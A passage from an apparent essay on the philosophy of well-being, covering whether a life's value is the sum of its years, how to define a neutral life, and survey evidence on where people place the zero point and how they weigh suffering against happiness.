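The balance account can't accept Velleman's view that some bad turns in a life are beyond compensation, however much happiness came before them. On this account, if redeeming a bad marriage is worth 10 units, then 10 units of something else is worth as much. The balance account seems right here. A woman who has sixty splendid years and then sees her last project fail has surely had a better life than someone who was bored for sixty years and then won a small prize.

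The judgement about the two lives might also depend on what the person wants. Bruckner's *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction* argues that desire theories can explain why some shapes are good for some people. A life that improves over time is better for someone who wants one, but it could be worse for an athlete who would much rather have her triumphs young. Or the judgement might be about meaning rather than well-being. Hammerton's *Well-Being and Meaning in Life* suggests that the same goods contribute to both but combine differently in each. A defender of the sum could then say that saving the marriage makes a life more meaningful without making it better for the person. This reply works better for the election than for the marriage, since it would be odd to tell a couple that working through their troubles did not benefit them.

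### Improvements and endings

Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm think that improvement is good in itself. According to Glasgow, someone whose well-being rises from 5 on Tuesday to 10 on Wednesday gains more than 5, because the rise is itself good. He also thinks a fall is bad in itself.

Fletcher objects that we could then benefit people by making the start of their lives worse. He imagines parents who could raise their child in a nice town but move to a duller one so that the child's life will have an upward slope. The child's adult life will be the same either way. Fletcher thinks the parents have no reason at all to do this. Glasgow answers that the benefit of a better slope is probably always smaller than the loss of well-being needed to get it, but Fletcher finds this answer too convenient.

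Glasgow's answer is less convenient than it looks. Suppose each rise adds half its size to the value of a life and each fall takes away half. Forwards Button and his twin each have a total of 52 units before this adjustment. Forwards Button's rises come to 18 units, so his life is worth 52 + 9 = 61, and his twin's is worth 52 − 9 = 43. If we cut Forwards Button's infancy from 2 units to 0, his total drops to 50 and his bonus rises to 10, so his life is worth 60. Such a cut always makes his life worse overall if a rise of one unit is worth less than one unit. But the parents would still have a small, outweighed reason to move, which Fletcher also rejects.

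The rises and falls between the first stage and the last cancel out, so the bonus depends only on those two. With k as the weight given to a rise or a fall,

V = (sum of all stages) + k × (last stage − first stage)

When k is a half, this amounts to multiplying the value of the last stage by one and a half and the value of the first stage by a half. That is close to Fletcher's own view, which he calls End of Life. He thinks well-being at the end of a life contributes more to its value than well-being at any other time, but he doesn't discount the beginning, so his view gives no reason to make a childhood worse.

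Fletcher supports End of Life with an example about dogs. One vet vaccinates dogs painfully, halfway through their lives, and puts them down painlessly. Another vaccinates them painlessly and puts them down painfully. The dogs forget the vaccination at once, so neither pain has any lasting effect. Most owners would choose the first vet, and Fletcher thinks they would be right to, for the dog's sake. But an owner will remember a painful death in a way they won't remember an injection, and it is hard to set this aside when imagining the choice.

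Glasgow and Fletcher also need to say how long a stage is. If a stage is fifteen years, the final one makes a large difference. If it is an hour, counting the final hour one and a half times adds almost nothing to the value of a seventy-five-year life, and the two Buttons' lives are again about equally good.

### One holiday more or less

If lifetime well-being isn't a sum, some good things might add nothing to it. Bramble distinguishes two versions of welfarism. On at-a-time welfarism, something is good only if it makes somebody better off at a particular time. On whole-life welfarism, which he defends, it is good only if it makes somebody's life as a whole better. An extra lick of a lollipop improves the moment but not the life, so Bramble thinks it isn't good at all. That would explain why no number of lollipop licks is worth as much as saving someone from an early death.

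Bramble compares the pleasure in a life with the colour in a painting. A tiny copy of a Jackson Pollock is more colourful than a huge Rothko in one or two drab colours, and making the Rothko bigger wouldn't make it more colourful. Similarly, he thinks a pleasure makes a life more pleasurable only if it brings something new. This view is attractive for pleasures like eating lollipops, but it would have to apply to pain as well, as would the claim that an oyster's pleasures don't add up. A year of torture would then make a life no more painful than a single day would, if every day felt the same.

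MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, makes a similar claim about people who have already had a full life. He argues that one beach holiday more or less doesn't change the value of such a life at all. When we mourn a friend who had a good life, we don't think it a pity that he had a toothache twenty years ago. If Aunt Tillie and Uncle Joe both had full and happy lives, it doesn't matter, in his view, that Tillie lived six years longer. Similarly, we don't think Rembrandt a greater painter when somebody discovers another of his self-portraits.

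The Rembrandt example is about how great an artist he was, not how good his life was for him. The holidays are a better example, but they raise a problem. MacLean allows that it matters whether a gifted teacher taught for forty years or only five, although a few years either way make no difference. But it would be odd if thirty-five more years mattered and no single one of them did, as with thousands of headaches in one life. The friend's toothache may have made his life slightly worse, even though it would be absurd to mention it at a funeral.

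### Rating the life of Jen

*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three psychological studies of how people judge whole lives. LitCharts' study guide to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes one of the stories that participants read. Jen, who never married and had no children, was extremely happy until she died instantly and painlessly in a car crash, at 30 in some versions and at 60 in others. Other versions added five more years, pleasant but less so than the years before.

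Participants rated Jen's total happiness about the same whether she died at 30 or at 60. They also rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly as better than the same life with the mildly pleasant years added. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. But adding moderately bad years to the end of a terrible life made people rate it as more desirable. The researchers named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps.

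If Jen's happy years were worth 8 units each and her extra years 4, the longer life would be worth 260 units rather than 240, but the average per year would fall from 8 to about 7.4. So the participants might have been judging by the average, which gives the wrong answer about people who die at 40. But the average would fall by the same amount wherever the milder years came. The effect was weaker when the researchers put those years in the middle of the life, so the ending seems to have had extra weight.

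Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, tested whether events after a person's death change how others rate that person's life. They asked 68 students to rate 18 short life stories from 0 to 100. In one, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease, and the world praises him until he dies at 75. In another, Jose, a political activist, spends the last forty years of his life in prison in terrible conditions. The students also read versions in which, after the men's deaths, Alex's drug turns out to cause birth defects and Jose's country comes to see him as a hero.

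| | Goodness of the life | With the later event | Total happiness | With the later event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 86.0 | 57.9 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Jose | 24.6 | 46.1 | 30.0 | 38.8 |

Students who learned about the birth defects rated Alex's life below that of Jerry, who has a job, a wife, two kids and a passion for fly-fishing, and whose life scored 68.1. A holist could accept that rating, since the discovery ruined what Alex had worked for. But nothing that happens after a man's death can change how happy he was. Rozin and Stellar suggest that the students' opinion of the life as a whole affected their answers about happiness, and that some of them may not have understood happiness as a total.

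Rozin and Stellar asked 38 other people how interesting a film or book each life would make. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with how good the lives seemed (a correlation of .06), so the students weren't just choosing the best story. Jerry's life was rated the least interesting, at 21.9.

This work extends the 2001 studies but doesn't repeat them. There is more evidence about short experiences. In one experiment, people who held a hand in painfully cold water preferred a longer trial to a shorter one if the extra time at the end hurt less. *Affective integration in climate change communication* reports that later experiments with pictures, smells and memory tasks found similar effects, and that a meta-analysis found these effects to be strong. Kahneman argues in *Living, and Thinking About It* that people who choose the longer trial are making a mistake, because they remember it as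 less bad even though it contained more pain.

We can't say the same about Jen, because the question at issue is whether a life's value is its total. But the participants also had to judge her total happiness, and 60 extremely happy years contain twice as much happiness as 30. People who get that wrong may also be unreliable judges of what the happiness was worth. Each participant read about only one of the two ages, though, so they couldn't compare the shorter life with the longer one.

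These experiments weaken the evidence from Velleman's first pair of lives. If people give extra weight to any good ending, they would prefer the rising life even if it were no better. But his two politicians end up equally well off, and so do the two married people. A bias towards happy endings can't explain why the election seems better than the lottery, so the case for holism should rest on examples like these last two.

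### Short lives

On the balance account, dying early matters only because of the years it removes. Holists can think that a short life is better or worse than the sum of its years. A politician who dies after ten years out of power has lost the chance to make those years worthwhile, so his life may be worse than their sum. A singer who dies at the height of her fame may have a better life than its length suggests, because it contains no decline. Velleman thinks someone can reasonably choose to die with a few good months left if that would give their life story a better ending.

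None of this applies easily to very young children. Fletcher considers children with conditions that will kill them within a few years, and thinks it is better for such a child if life gets better rather than worse. But a three-year-old's life contains hardly any of the struggles and rewards that Velleman's examples depend on. So either endings or improvements matter in themselves, or our preference for a life that improves is the same bias that the experiments found.

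The steer has even less of a story, and Velleman denies that a cow's life as a whole has any value for the cow. If the values of the steer's years do add up, their order makes no difference, because every year is worth 7.5 units. If the last year counts one and a half times, each of the steer's possible lives is worth 3.75 units more, so the steer still loses 75 by dying at two.

The weight matters more if the steer would have been ill in old age. If its twelfth year would have been worth −7.5, the longer life would total 75, and the steer would lose 60 by dying at two. With the last year counted one and a half times, the long life is worth 71.25 and the short one 18.75, so the steer loses 52.5. On these figures, the farmer could take only 7.5 units off the loss by arguing that killing the steer in its prime spared it a bad ending.

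## What a neutral life is

In every total so far, we have assumed that a life worth more than zero is good and a life worth less than zero is bad. This is true only if zero marks a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. We need to know where that point is to say that the steer's two years were a good life, but not to say that living to 12 would have given it a better one.

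### Differences and zeros

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, imagines four lives at 10, 6, 5 and 3 on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The gap between 10 and 6 is twice the gap between 5 and 3 wherever the zero is placed. But we can't say that the life at 10 is twice as good as the life at 5, because if the zero were three units lower, the same two lives would score 13 and 8.

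The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales have the same limitation. Zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, which Brown points out was an arbitrary choice, since Fahrenheit's zero is somewhere else. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, because in Fahrenheit they are 68 and 50 degrees. The Kelvin scale has a true zero, the lowest possible temperature, so its ratios are meaningful. On that scale the warmer day is about 3.5% hotter.

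To call a life good, we need a zero that is no more arbitrary than the zero of the Kelvin scale, but it must lie above the bottom of the scale, because bad lives fall below it. *Goodness is reducible to betterness* (Broome, 1993) compares width with attractiveness. The zero of width is at the bottom of its scale, because nothing can be narrower than an object with no width. The zero of attractiveness is somewhere in the middle, with repellent things below it, and is probably vague. Broome expects the zero of goodness, if there is one, to be like the zero of attractiveness.

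We don't seem to need a zero point to measure the harm of dying. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), Broome defines this harm as the difference between how good your whole life will be if you go on living and how good it will be if you die now. If we added 100 to the value of every life, the steer's two possible lives would be worth 115 and 190, and it would still lose 75 by dying at two. But we couldn't tell from the 115 whether it had a good life, just as we can't tell from "20 degrees" whether a pond is frozen until we know the scale.

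However, we got the 75 by adding up years, which requires a zero point for each year. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, show how much the choice of zero matters. Suppose somebody will live another 30 years if we save them, and will rate their life 7 out of 10 throughout. If the neutral point is 5, each year adds 2 points and the 30 years are worth 60. If it is 2, each year adds 5 points and the same 30 years are worth 150, or 2.5 times as much.

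Dupret and Plant see problems with every place for the neutral point on such a scale. The middle seems natural because someone neither satisfied nor dissatisfied presumably has a well-being of zero, but many people rate their lives below 5, and it would follow that extending their lives is bad for them. If the neutral point is at the bottom, no life could be bad, even one of constant agony. A number in between avoids both results, but no theory supports it. Dupret and Plant suggest the answer depends on what well-being is. A hedonist can put zero at the point on a happiness scale where someone is neither happy nor unhappy, while someone who thinks well-being is life satisfaction may let each person decide where their own zero is.

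Broome gives a more general definition of the yearly zero. According to *Weighing Lives*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his 2004 book of that name, it is the level of well-being at which going on living would be neither better nor worse for you. Applying this definition only requires comparing a longer life with a shorter one. *A Life Worth Living* (2004), the book's chapter on this, points out that if dying never harms us, as Epicurus thought, every level is neutral and there is no single zero. The chapter rejects his view. Most people think that going on living is better for them at some levels and worse at others, so they should accept that there is a yearly zero, even if they can't say exactly where it is.

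### Better than what?

Broome argues that "good" usually means better than some obvious standard. "It's a good thing you remembered the corkscrew", for example, means that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it. Parfit wrote that a good life is "better than nothing", and Brown asks what the standard is in that case. If the ketchup has run out and somebody offers you vinegar for your chips, "better than nothing" means better than plain chips. A dying patient can similarly ask whether the last few months would be better than nothing, meaning better than the life so far without those months. But when we ask about a whole life, there is no life so far to serve as the standard.

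One suggestion is that a life is good if having it is better for the person than never existing. Many philosophers deny that anything can be better or worse for someone than never existing, and if they are right, this definition implies that no life is good, bad or even neutral. Brown's test case is Annabelle, whose life is wretched and who resents her parents for conceiving her. It seems coherent to say that she has a bad life but that coming into existence didn't harm her, since she couldn't have had a better life by not existing. The definition rules this out because it treats whether her life is bad and whether existing harmed her as the same question. Some who think that existence can benefit us also treat these as separate questions, because they argue from the goodness of a life to the benefit of existing.

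On the balance account, the natural standard is a balance of zero, so a good life contains more good than bad. As we saw, it is hard to explain "more good than bad" if pain counts for more than pleasure. Brown adds that some theories of well-being have no separate goods and bads to weigh. Suppose one life is better than another if and only if it is rational to prefer it, and a painter should want more solitude when she has work to do and less when she has none. We can't count solitude as simply good or bad for her, because whether more of it improves her life depends on what else is in it. We might still be able to rank all her possible lives, but we couldn't tell from the ranking which of them were good.

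### A lifelong coma

We could instead pick a life that is clearly neutral and compare other lives with it. An empty life contains nothing that is good or bad for us. The usual example is a person in a coma from birth to death. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, define a neutral life as one that is as good for the individual as a life without any experiences, and by convention give it a value of zero. As we saw, setting zero at an empty life works even if pain counts for more than pleasure.

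Broome asks whether it would have been better if a person in a lifelong coma had never lived, and thinks we might plausibly say yes, in which case we would surely call the life bad. Even people who answer no can understand the question, so an empty life can't be neutral just because of what "neutral" means. This is a version of the open-question argument that G. E. Moore used against attempts to define "good" as a natural property such as pleasure. One could also think the coma is better than neutral. If being alive were good in itself, which *The Neutrality of Life* denies, an empty life would contain at least that good.

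Brown replies that anyone who thinks the comatose life is bad must think it contains something bad, such as the absence of pleasure, in which case it isn't really empty. But we would then have to say how much pleasure is absent. A coma lacks both the pleasure of an ordinary life and the pleasure of the best life anyone could have, and the definition needs a particular amount.

Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, finds an ambiguity in a later version of Broome's argument, which compares a life at zero throughout to a lifelong coma. Broome thinks that such a life is perhaps as bad as the coma, and that it would plausibly be better if it never started. He concludes that adding a person makes the world better only if the person's life is some way above zero. Bykvist replies that if the coma were bad for the person, it would be better for her to die than to stay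 in it, so her well-being would be below zero rather than at zero. The badness must therefore be impersonal, which means that the coma makes the world worse without being bad for her.

Broome's explanation is that a life in a coma is meaningless. Bykvist replies that this doesn't show up in a record of how well the person is doing at each moment. A row of zeros could describe a coma, or it could describe someone who pursues worthwhile projects and whose pleasure in looking forward to success exactly cancels the discomfort of the work. Whether or not Broome can answer this, Broome's argument gives no reason to think that the coma is worse than neutral for the person in it. Bykvist tests that by asking whether a shorter life would be better for the person, which doesn't require comparing her life with never existing.

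### How a life's value changes as it lengthens

Brown calls a shorter life a truncation of a longer one if the two are the same until the shorter one ends. The steer's 2-year life is a truncation of its 12-year life if its first two years are the same in both. The 2-year life has truncations of its own, lasting one year, one day, one second and so on. Brown assumes that every life has some length and that we can always imagine a shorter one, so there is no shortest truncation.

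More of a good thing is usually better, and more of a bad thing is usually worse. Brown concludes that a life is good if it gets constantly better as it lengthens, bad if it gets constantly worse, and neutral if its length never affects its value. By this definition, a comatose life is bad if a long one is worse for the person than a short one, and neutral if the length doesn't matter. People who disagree about comas can therefore accept the same definition.

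Most lives get better at some times and worse at others, so we need a way to extend the principle to them. One way, which Brown traces to Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, starts from a woman who loses her legs in a car accident. Her future is worth living if it will make her life as a whole better than it would have been if she had died in the accident. We can ask the same question about earlier and earlier times in her life, each time comparing her whole life with one that ended then. When she is a minute old, nearly her whole life is in the future, so a good future is almost the same thing as a good life. Her life is good if it is worth more than the value that these shortened lives approach as their length approaches zero.

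As we truncate the steer's life earlier and earlier, its value approaches 0. The steer gains 7.5 units a year, so a life of one day is worth about 0.02 units. The whole life is worth 15, so it is good. If we added 100 to every value, very short truncations would approach 100 and the whole life would be worth 115, which is still good because it is above 100. When a scale's zero is arbitrary, we can therefore find the value that the truncations approach and subtract it from every value, which makes the steer's life worth 15 again.

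Brown has to refine this definition to cover some odd cases. The value of a life might not approach any number as the life gets shorter, so he avoids mentioning a limit. In his version, a life is good if there is some point such that the whole life is better, by at least some fixed margin, than it would have been had it ended then or at any earlier time. The margin is needed for lives like one whose value starts at 0, sinks to −1 halfway through and climbs back to exactly 0. This life is better than any shortened version of it, but the difference shrinks to zero as the versions get shorter, so the definition correctly counts it as neutral.

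Broome extends the principle differently, and Bykvist sets out the steps. Someone's life is neutral for them at a time if continuing in the same way would be exactly as good for them as stopping. It is constantly neutral if this is true at every time. A good life is defined as one better than a constantly neutral life, and a bad life as one worse. Broome doubts that this notion is especially useful. Bykvist finds that surprising, because a utilitarian who wonders whether to create a new person will surely want to know whether the life would be good for that person. Broome's version fails if no life is constantly neutral, and it is unclear how to apply it if several are and some are better than others.

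### A good life that is worse than a neutral one

Both versions can go wrong. In Brown's example, the value of one life grows steadily from 0 to 1 as it lengthens, while another life is worth 2 whatever its length.

| | Value after a tenth of the life | Value after half | Value of the whole life | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing life | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | good |
| Flat life | 2 | 2 | 2 | neutral |

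The growing life is good because it constantly gets better, and the flat life is neutral because it never changes. Yet the flat life is worth more, so a good life would be worse than a neutral one. No placement of zero allows this, because zero would have to be below 1, the value of the growing life, and also equal to 2, the value of the flat life. On Broome's version, the growing life would be bad because it is worse than the flat one, even though it gets better with every moment.

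Neutral lives also have to be equally good. Suppose one neutral life were at 2 and another at 4, and we compared lives at 10 and 6. Measured from 2, the better life is twice as good as the other, because it is 8 units up and the other is 4. Measured from 4, it is three times as good, because it is 6 units up and the other is 2. A life can't be both twice and three times as good as another.

One might hope that a cleverer definition based on truncations would avoid these problems. Brown proves that none can, as long as it has to work for every possible way of assigning values to lives. His theorem concerns definitions that meet three conditions:

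- There must be exactly one point on the scale that has all the good lives above it and all the bad lives below it, with any neutral lives exactly on it.
- Which lives are good must not change if we shift or stretch the whole scale, just as water doesn't freeze any sooner if we measure it in Fahrenheit.
- Only the values of the lives and the facts about which lives are truncations of which may affect the result, so that we can't simply pick a favourite life and call it neutral.

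The proof uses a case in which there is a life at every whole number, including the negative ones, and each life has the same value however short we make it. Suppose we add 1 to all the values. This only shifts the scale, so each life must keep its valence, meaning that it stays good, bad or neutral. But the life that was at 5 is now at 6, and the set of values is unchanged, so this life must have the valence that the life at 6 had. By the same reasoning, all the lives have the same valence. They can't all be neutral, because they aren't equally good. They can't all be good, because the neutral level would then have to be below every value, and there is no lowest value. They can't all be bad either, because there is no highest value for the neutral level to be above.

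### Lives of vanishing length

The ladder is an odd set of lives, because two lives lasting a nanosecond could differ in value as much as two lives lasting a century. Brown suggests excluding such cases by requiring that all lives approach the same value as their length approaches zero, a condition he calls convergence. It seems plausible, since 80-year lives can be wonderful or dreadful, but it is hard to see how two 80-second lives could differ as much. The flat life fails this requirement because its value stays at 2 as it gets shorter, while the growing life's value approaches 0.

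Convergence is not quite enough to fix a single zero. Suppose there are endlessly many lives that all start from 0 and grow at different steady rates, each twice the one before. Doubling all the values leaves this set of lives unchanged, so they must all have the same valence. They are presumably all good, but then zero could be at 0 or at any negative number, and the first condition requires exactly one possible place. Brown relaxes that condition and chooses the highest place available, which is 0. Alternatively, we can require at least one life whose length makes no difference to its value. With that requirement and convergence, the approach Brown traces to Blackorby and his co-authors agrees with Broome's, and both give a single zero.

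A drawback of convergence is that it excludes some theories of well-being, such as average hedonism, which values a life by its average pleasure per unit of time. On this theory, a life with a steady 2 units of pleasure a year is worth 2 and a life with a steady 1 unit is worth 1, even if they last only a second, so their values never converge. Both lives would also count as neutral because their length makes no difference to their value, although an average hedonist would surely call both good. Average hedonism gives such bad results about when it is better to die that excluding it is not much of a drawback.

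Some preference theories are harder to give up. Suppose a woman strongly prefers not to have been conceived through sexual assault. Given two lives that are exactly the same from the inside, in neither of which she learns how she was conceived, she prefers the one that didn't begin with an assault. Shortening the two lives doesn't weaken her preference, because even the shortest truncation has the same origin as the whole life. If such preferences determine how good her life is, the values of the two lives don't converge as they get shorter. One could reply that only preferences about her own life affect her well-being, and that an event before her birth that never affected her experience is not part of her life. Brown thinks this reply is reasonable but contentious, and that other examples may be harder to dismiss.

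A similar problem arises for anyone who thinks that every human life is better than every pig's life. A shorter life is no less human, since a newborn is as human as an adult. If some human lives get constantly worse as they lengthen and some pigs' lives don't, convergence implies that those human lives are worse than those pigs' lives. John Stuart Mill claimed that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig, but Brown thinks Mill's reason was that humans can enjoy higher pleasures, and a very short human life contains few of those. On that reading, Mill could still agree that a human life with no higher pleasures and a lot of pain is worse than a happy pig's life.

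Someone who rejects convergence and also denies that we can compare a life with never existing may have to reject all of these definitions. Brown thinks such a person could look for another definition, leave "good life" undefined, or stop relying on a zero altogether. The last choice would have large consequences for population ethics, because without a zero we can't compare the total well-being of populations of different sizes.

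### Everyday tests

*Five Tests for What Makes a Life Worth Living* (Smuts 2013) examines some more familiar ways of telling whether a life is worth living. As we saw, Smuts thinks that whether a life is worth living depends on more than welfare, but most of the problems he finds would still arise if we used the tests only to judge personal value.

Albert Camus connected the question of whether life is worth living with suicide. In its simplest form, the test is whether the person wants to end their life. But a teenager whose boyfriend of two weeks has just left her might want to die even though her life is well worth living, and people with terrible lives may go on living because they fear death. Smuts instead asks whether the person should end their life, with exceptions for cases where suicide would affect others or lead to a worse afterlife. But suicide ends only the rest of a life, so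 whether someone should commit it doesn't tell us whether their whole life is good. To judge the whole life, we would have to ask at birth, when suicide is impossible.

Nietzsche imagined a demon who tells you that you will live the same life again and again. One might think your life is worth living if you should welcome this news. Smuts objects that repeating something can make it less valuable. If a man with amnesia writes the same great poem a hundred times, the hundredth time is less of an achievement than the first. Similarly, a life that is only just worth living once may not be worth living twice. And if you wouldn't remember the earlier lives, it is unclear why you should care whether there are any more.

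Another test is whether you would choose to live a different life after this one. Cicero has the Roman statesman Cato say on his deathbed that he would refuse to go back to his cradle, and a character in David Hume's *Dialogues* treats this as evidence that even the best human lives are bad. But Cato may simply have had enough of life, which can happen even after a very good one. A more promising test, from Bernard Williams, is whether you would prefer never to have been born, as Job did when he lost his children and his wealth. This test at least concerns the whole life, but people can be wrong about their own lives, as the teenager is if she wishes she had never been born.

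Smuts therefore replaces the person's own opinion with the judgement of a benevolent caretaker, who knows in advance everything that will happen in the life and decides whether to let it start. This avoids the problems of timing, repetition and bad judgement, but it is circular, as he recognises. A caretaker who knows everything also knows whether the life is worth living, and one who doesn't know that needs a theory to work it out. A theory of personal value would have to include a zero point. Without a definition like one of Brown's, the caretaker may know how much pleasure and pain a steer's life will contain and still not know whether the life is good.

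The caretaker might also find some lives that she has no reason either to allow or to prevent. James Yeates, who writes about animals, thinks some lives are neither worth living nor worth avoiding, and Smuts agrees. If some of these lives were better than others, there would be more than one zero, which would be a problem for Brown. If the category exists only because the line between lives worth living and lives worth avoiding is vague, there may still be just one zero, though we couldn't say exactly where it is.

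### The steer's zero

On the balance account, with all its years alike, the steer's life meets the convergence condition and gets steadily better as it lengthens, so the +15 really is above zero. We get that figure by comparing the two years with a life that ended almost as soon as it began, so we don't have to say how things would have been for a steer that never existed. A defender of farming could fairly claim that the steer had a good life without first deciding whether existence can be a benefit.

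How far the steer's life is above zero depends on what counts as zero for a year. In these figures, a year counts as zero when its good and bad are equal. Raising that point has the same effect on the calculations as setting a critical level. If a neutral year had 5 more units of good than bad, each of the steer's years would add 2.5 units instead of 7.5.

| Surplus of good in a neutral year | Life of 2 years | Life of 12 years | The 10 years it lost |
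|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +15 | +90 | +75 |
| 5 | +5 | +30 | +25 |
| 8 | −1 | −6 | −5 |

Wherever the zero for a year is set, the short life is worth a sixth as much as the long one, unless both are worth nothing. Moving the zero, like changing the weight of pain, can only change the sign of all three values together. So if the steer's years were alike, its life was good for it if and only if it lost something by dying. Without using any units, vets and pet owners judge what an animal has to lose when they ask whether an old dog would be better off living another month.

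The result is different if an animal's pleasures don't add up over time, which was one way of avoiding the conclusion about the oyster. A longer life would then be no better for the steer than a shorter one. If its pains didn't add up either, its life would be neutral however pleasant each day was. So anyone who thinks a contented steer obviously has a good life should accept that more of that life would have been better for it.

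## Estimating the balance in actual lives

The steer's 20 units of good and 5 of bad are invented. To estimate the balance of a real life, researchers need a unit, a weight for the bad relative to the good, and a zero point. When they study people, they mostly get these by asking them.

### Where people put the zero

To use people's 0-to-10 ratings of their lives, we need to know which rating is neutral. Dupret and Plant have collected the surveys meant to identify it.

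| What people had to judge | Neutral point | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| The level at which life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
| The level at which life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 2.00 | 75, UK |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK |
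| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128, UK |
| The lowest acceptable level for an extra year of life | 6.05 | 101, probably UK |

The eight results average 2.82, but six are below 2.6 and two are above 5. The wording seems to explain most of the gap, since questions about death or existence get low answers and questions about satisfaction or acceptability get high ones. One pilot survey, the Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, produced both the 1.26 and the 5.30.

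Someone who rates their life at 3 may be dissatisfied with it and still want to go on living, because they expect things to improve or are afraid of dying. In *A new method for valuing health*, 76 people chose between ten years in a given state of health and immediate death. Eighteen of them never chose death, even though the worst state combined extreme pain with confinement to bed, and fourteen of these couldn't think of any health problem that would make them choose it. Either no state of health is bad enough to make life bad for these people, or their answers reflect something other than how good those ten years would be. If fear of death lowers the neutral point that people's answers imply, the true neutral point is higher than the low results suggest.

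The choice of neutral point greatly affects estimates of how many people have bad lives. *Global life satisfaction distribution* (Grilo 2022) estimates how ratings are spread across 142 countries with 95% of the world's population. With a neutral point of 0.949, a figure between the African and British results available at the time, 6.4% of people are below neutral. On the same distribution, a little over a fifth are below a neutral point of 2.82, and just over half are below 5.30. People were also rating their lives at present, not their lives as a whole.

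Adding up years also requires assuming that every step on the scale is the same size. Fabian (2024) discusses critics who deny that we know this, and who show that different assumptions about the steps can reverse the sign of many results in research on life satisfaction. Such assumptions can also reverse the sign of a single life's balance. Suppose the neutral point is 2 and a man spends ten years at 1 and ten at 4. With equal steps, his balance is −10 + 20 = +10. If the step from 1 to 2 is three times as large as each step above it, his balance is −30 + 20 = −10. The Happier Lives Institute found tentative evidence that people treat the steps as roughly equal in size.

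### Counting the hours

Another approach is to ask people how they feel during the day and add up the answers. Daniel Kahneman favoured this because people make mistakes when they predict how they will feel. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* describes two methods. In experience sampling, researchers contact people at random moments and ask how they feel. In the day reconstruction method, people go through the previous day episode by episode. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* tested a short version of the day reconstruction method in seven countries. The interviews took at most 15 minutes, and most people covered only a morning, an afternoon or an evening.

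We could then subtract the average strength of the bad feelings from that of the good ones. This assumes that a 4 for worry cancels a 4 for happiness, and that one person's 4 is as strong as another's. The U-index avoids the second assumption by measuring only the share of time that people spend in an unpleasant state. An activity counts as unpleasant if its strongest feeling is a bad one, so an hour rated 4 for stress is unpleasant if happiness is rated 3 but not if it is rated 5. *How Ethnoracial Groups Spend Their Time* applies the index to 102,796 activities that 37,088 Americans reported in 2010, 2012 and 2013.

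The U-index gives every unpleasant hour the same weight, however bad it is. A man who is in agony for a tenth of his waking hours scores better than a man who is slightly stressed for a fifth of them. A low U-index means that most of someone's hours are pleasant, but the balance could still be negative if the unpleasant ones are bad enough.

Matt Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene used a more direct question in an unpublished study of 8,500 people. According to a passage by the philosopher William MacAskill in Fast Company Middle East's *The surprising benefit of learning to resist the urge to skip*, they asked people at random times whether they would skip to the end of what they were doing if it would still get done without their experiencing it. People would have skipped about 40% of their lives. Their bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of the good ones, and for more than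 a tenth of people the bad outweighed the good. The sample was wealthier and better educated than average.

The zero point here is having no experience at all, which fits the balance account better than the middle of a satisfaction scale does. But people might skip a mildly pleasant train journey because they are impatient for dinner, forgetting that dinner would come anyway and they would only lose the journey. That would make their lives look worse than they are.

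The average balance in this study is about +40 for every 100 units of good. It would be negative if bad experiences counted for more than about 1.7 times their reported amount. However, the tally may already give suffering extra weight, because people who hate pain will give up more pleasure to skip it. In that case, weighting the bad again would count the same thing twice.

Some surveys ask people to compare the happiness and suffering in their own lives. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports one, cited by MacAskill, in which 16% of Americans said their lives contained more suffering than happiness, 40% said more happiness than suffering and 44% said the two were equal. If suffering counts for even slightly more than happiness, the 44% have slightly bad lives, and 60% of respondents have bad lives. Only 9% wished they had never been born, so at least 7% did not wish this even though they thought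 their lives contained more suffering than happiness. They may think life contains goods other than happiness.

### How much happiness makes up for suffering

In the first experiment of *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), 474 Americans imagined a world with 1,000 inhabitants. Some read that each inhabitant was either extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with experiences like torture. Others read that everyone's life contained both, in the same proportions. Both groups then gave the share of happiness that would make it better for this world to exist than not. The average was about 75% in both versions, or three times as much happiness as suffering.

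Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the answers may not show that people give extra weight to suffering. In another experiment, the researchers told 278 people that the good and bad experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that the inhabitants would consider an hour of each neutral overall. On average, people still wanted the inhabitants to be happy about 60% of the time, or one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of people said 50% or 51%. The average combines a large group who weighted the two equally with others who wanted much more happiness.

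An experiment with 356 people gives more reason for caution. It used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, where 1 was very mild happiness and −1 very mild unhappiness. The last column below gives the share of people who must be happy for the units of happiness and unhappiness to add up to zero.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share required | Share at which units cancel |
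|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 72% | 50% |
| +1 | −100 | 82% | 99% |
| +100 | −1 | 62% | 1% |
| +1 | −1 | 65% | 50% |

In the second row, 82 slightly happy people have 82 units of happiness and the other 18 have 1,800 units of suffering. If we read this as a weight, suffering counts about a twentieth as much as happiness. The third row implies that suffering counts about 160 times as much as happiness. People clearly weren't multiplying, so we shouldn't treat an average of 75% or 60% as the weight they give to each unit of suffering.

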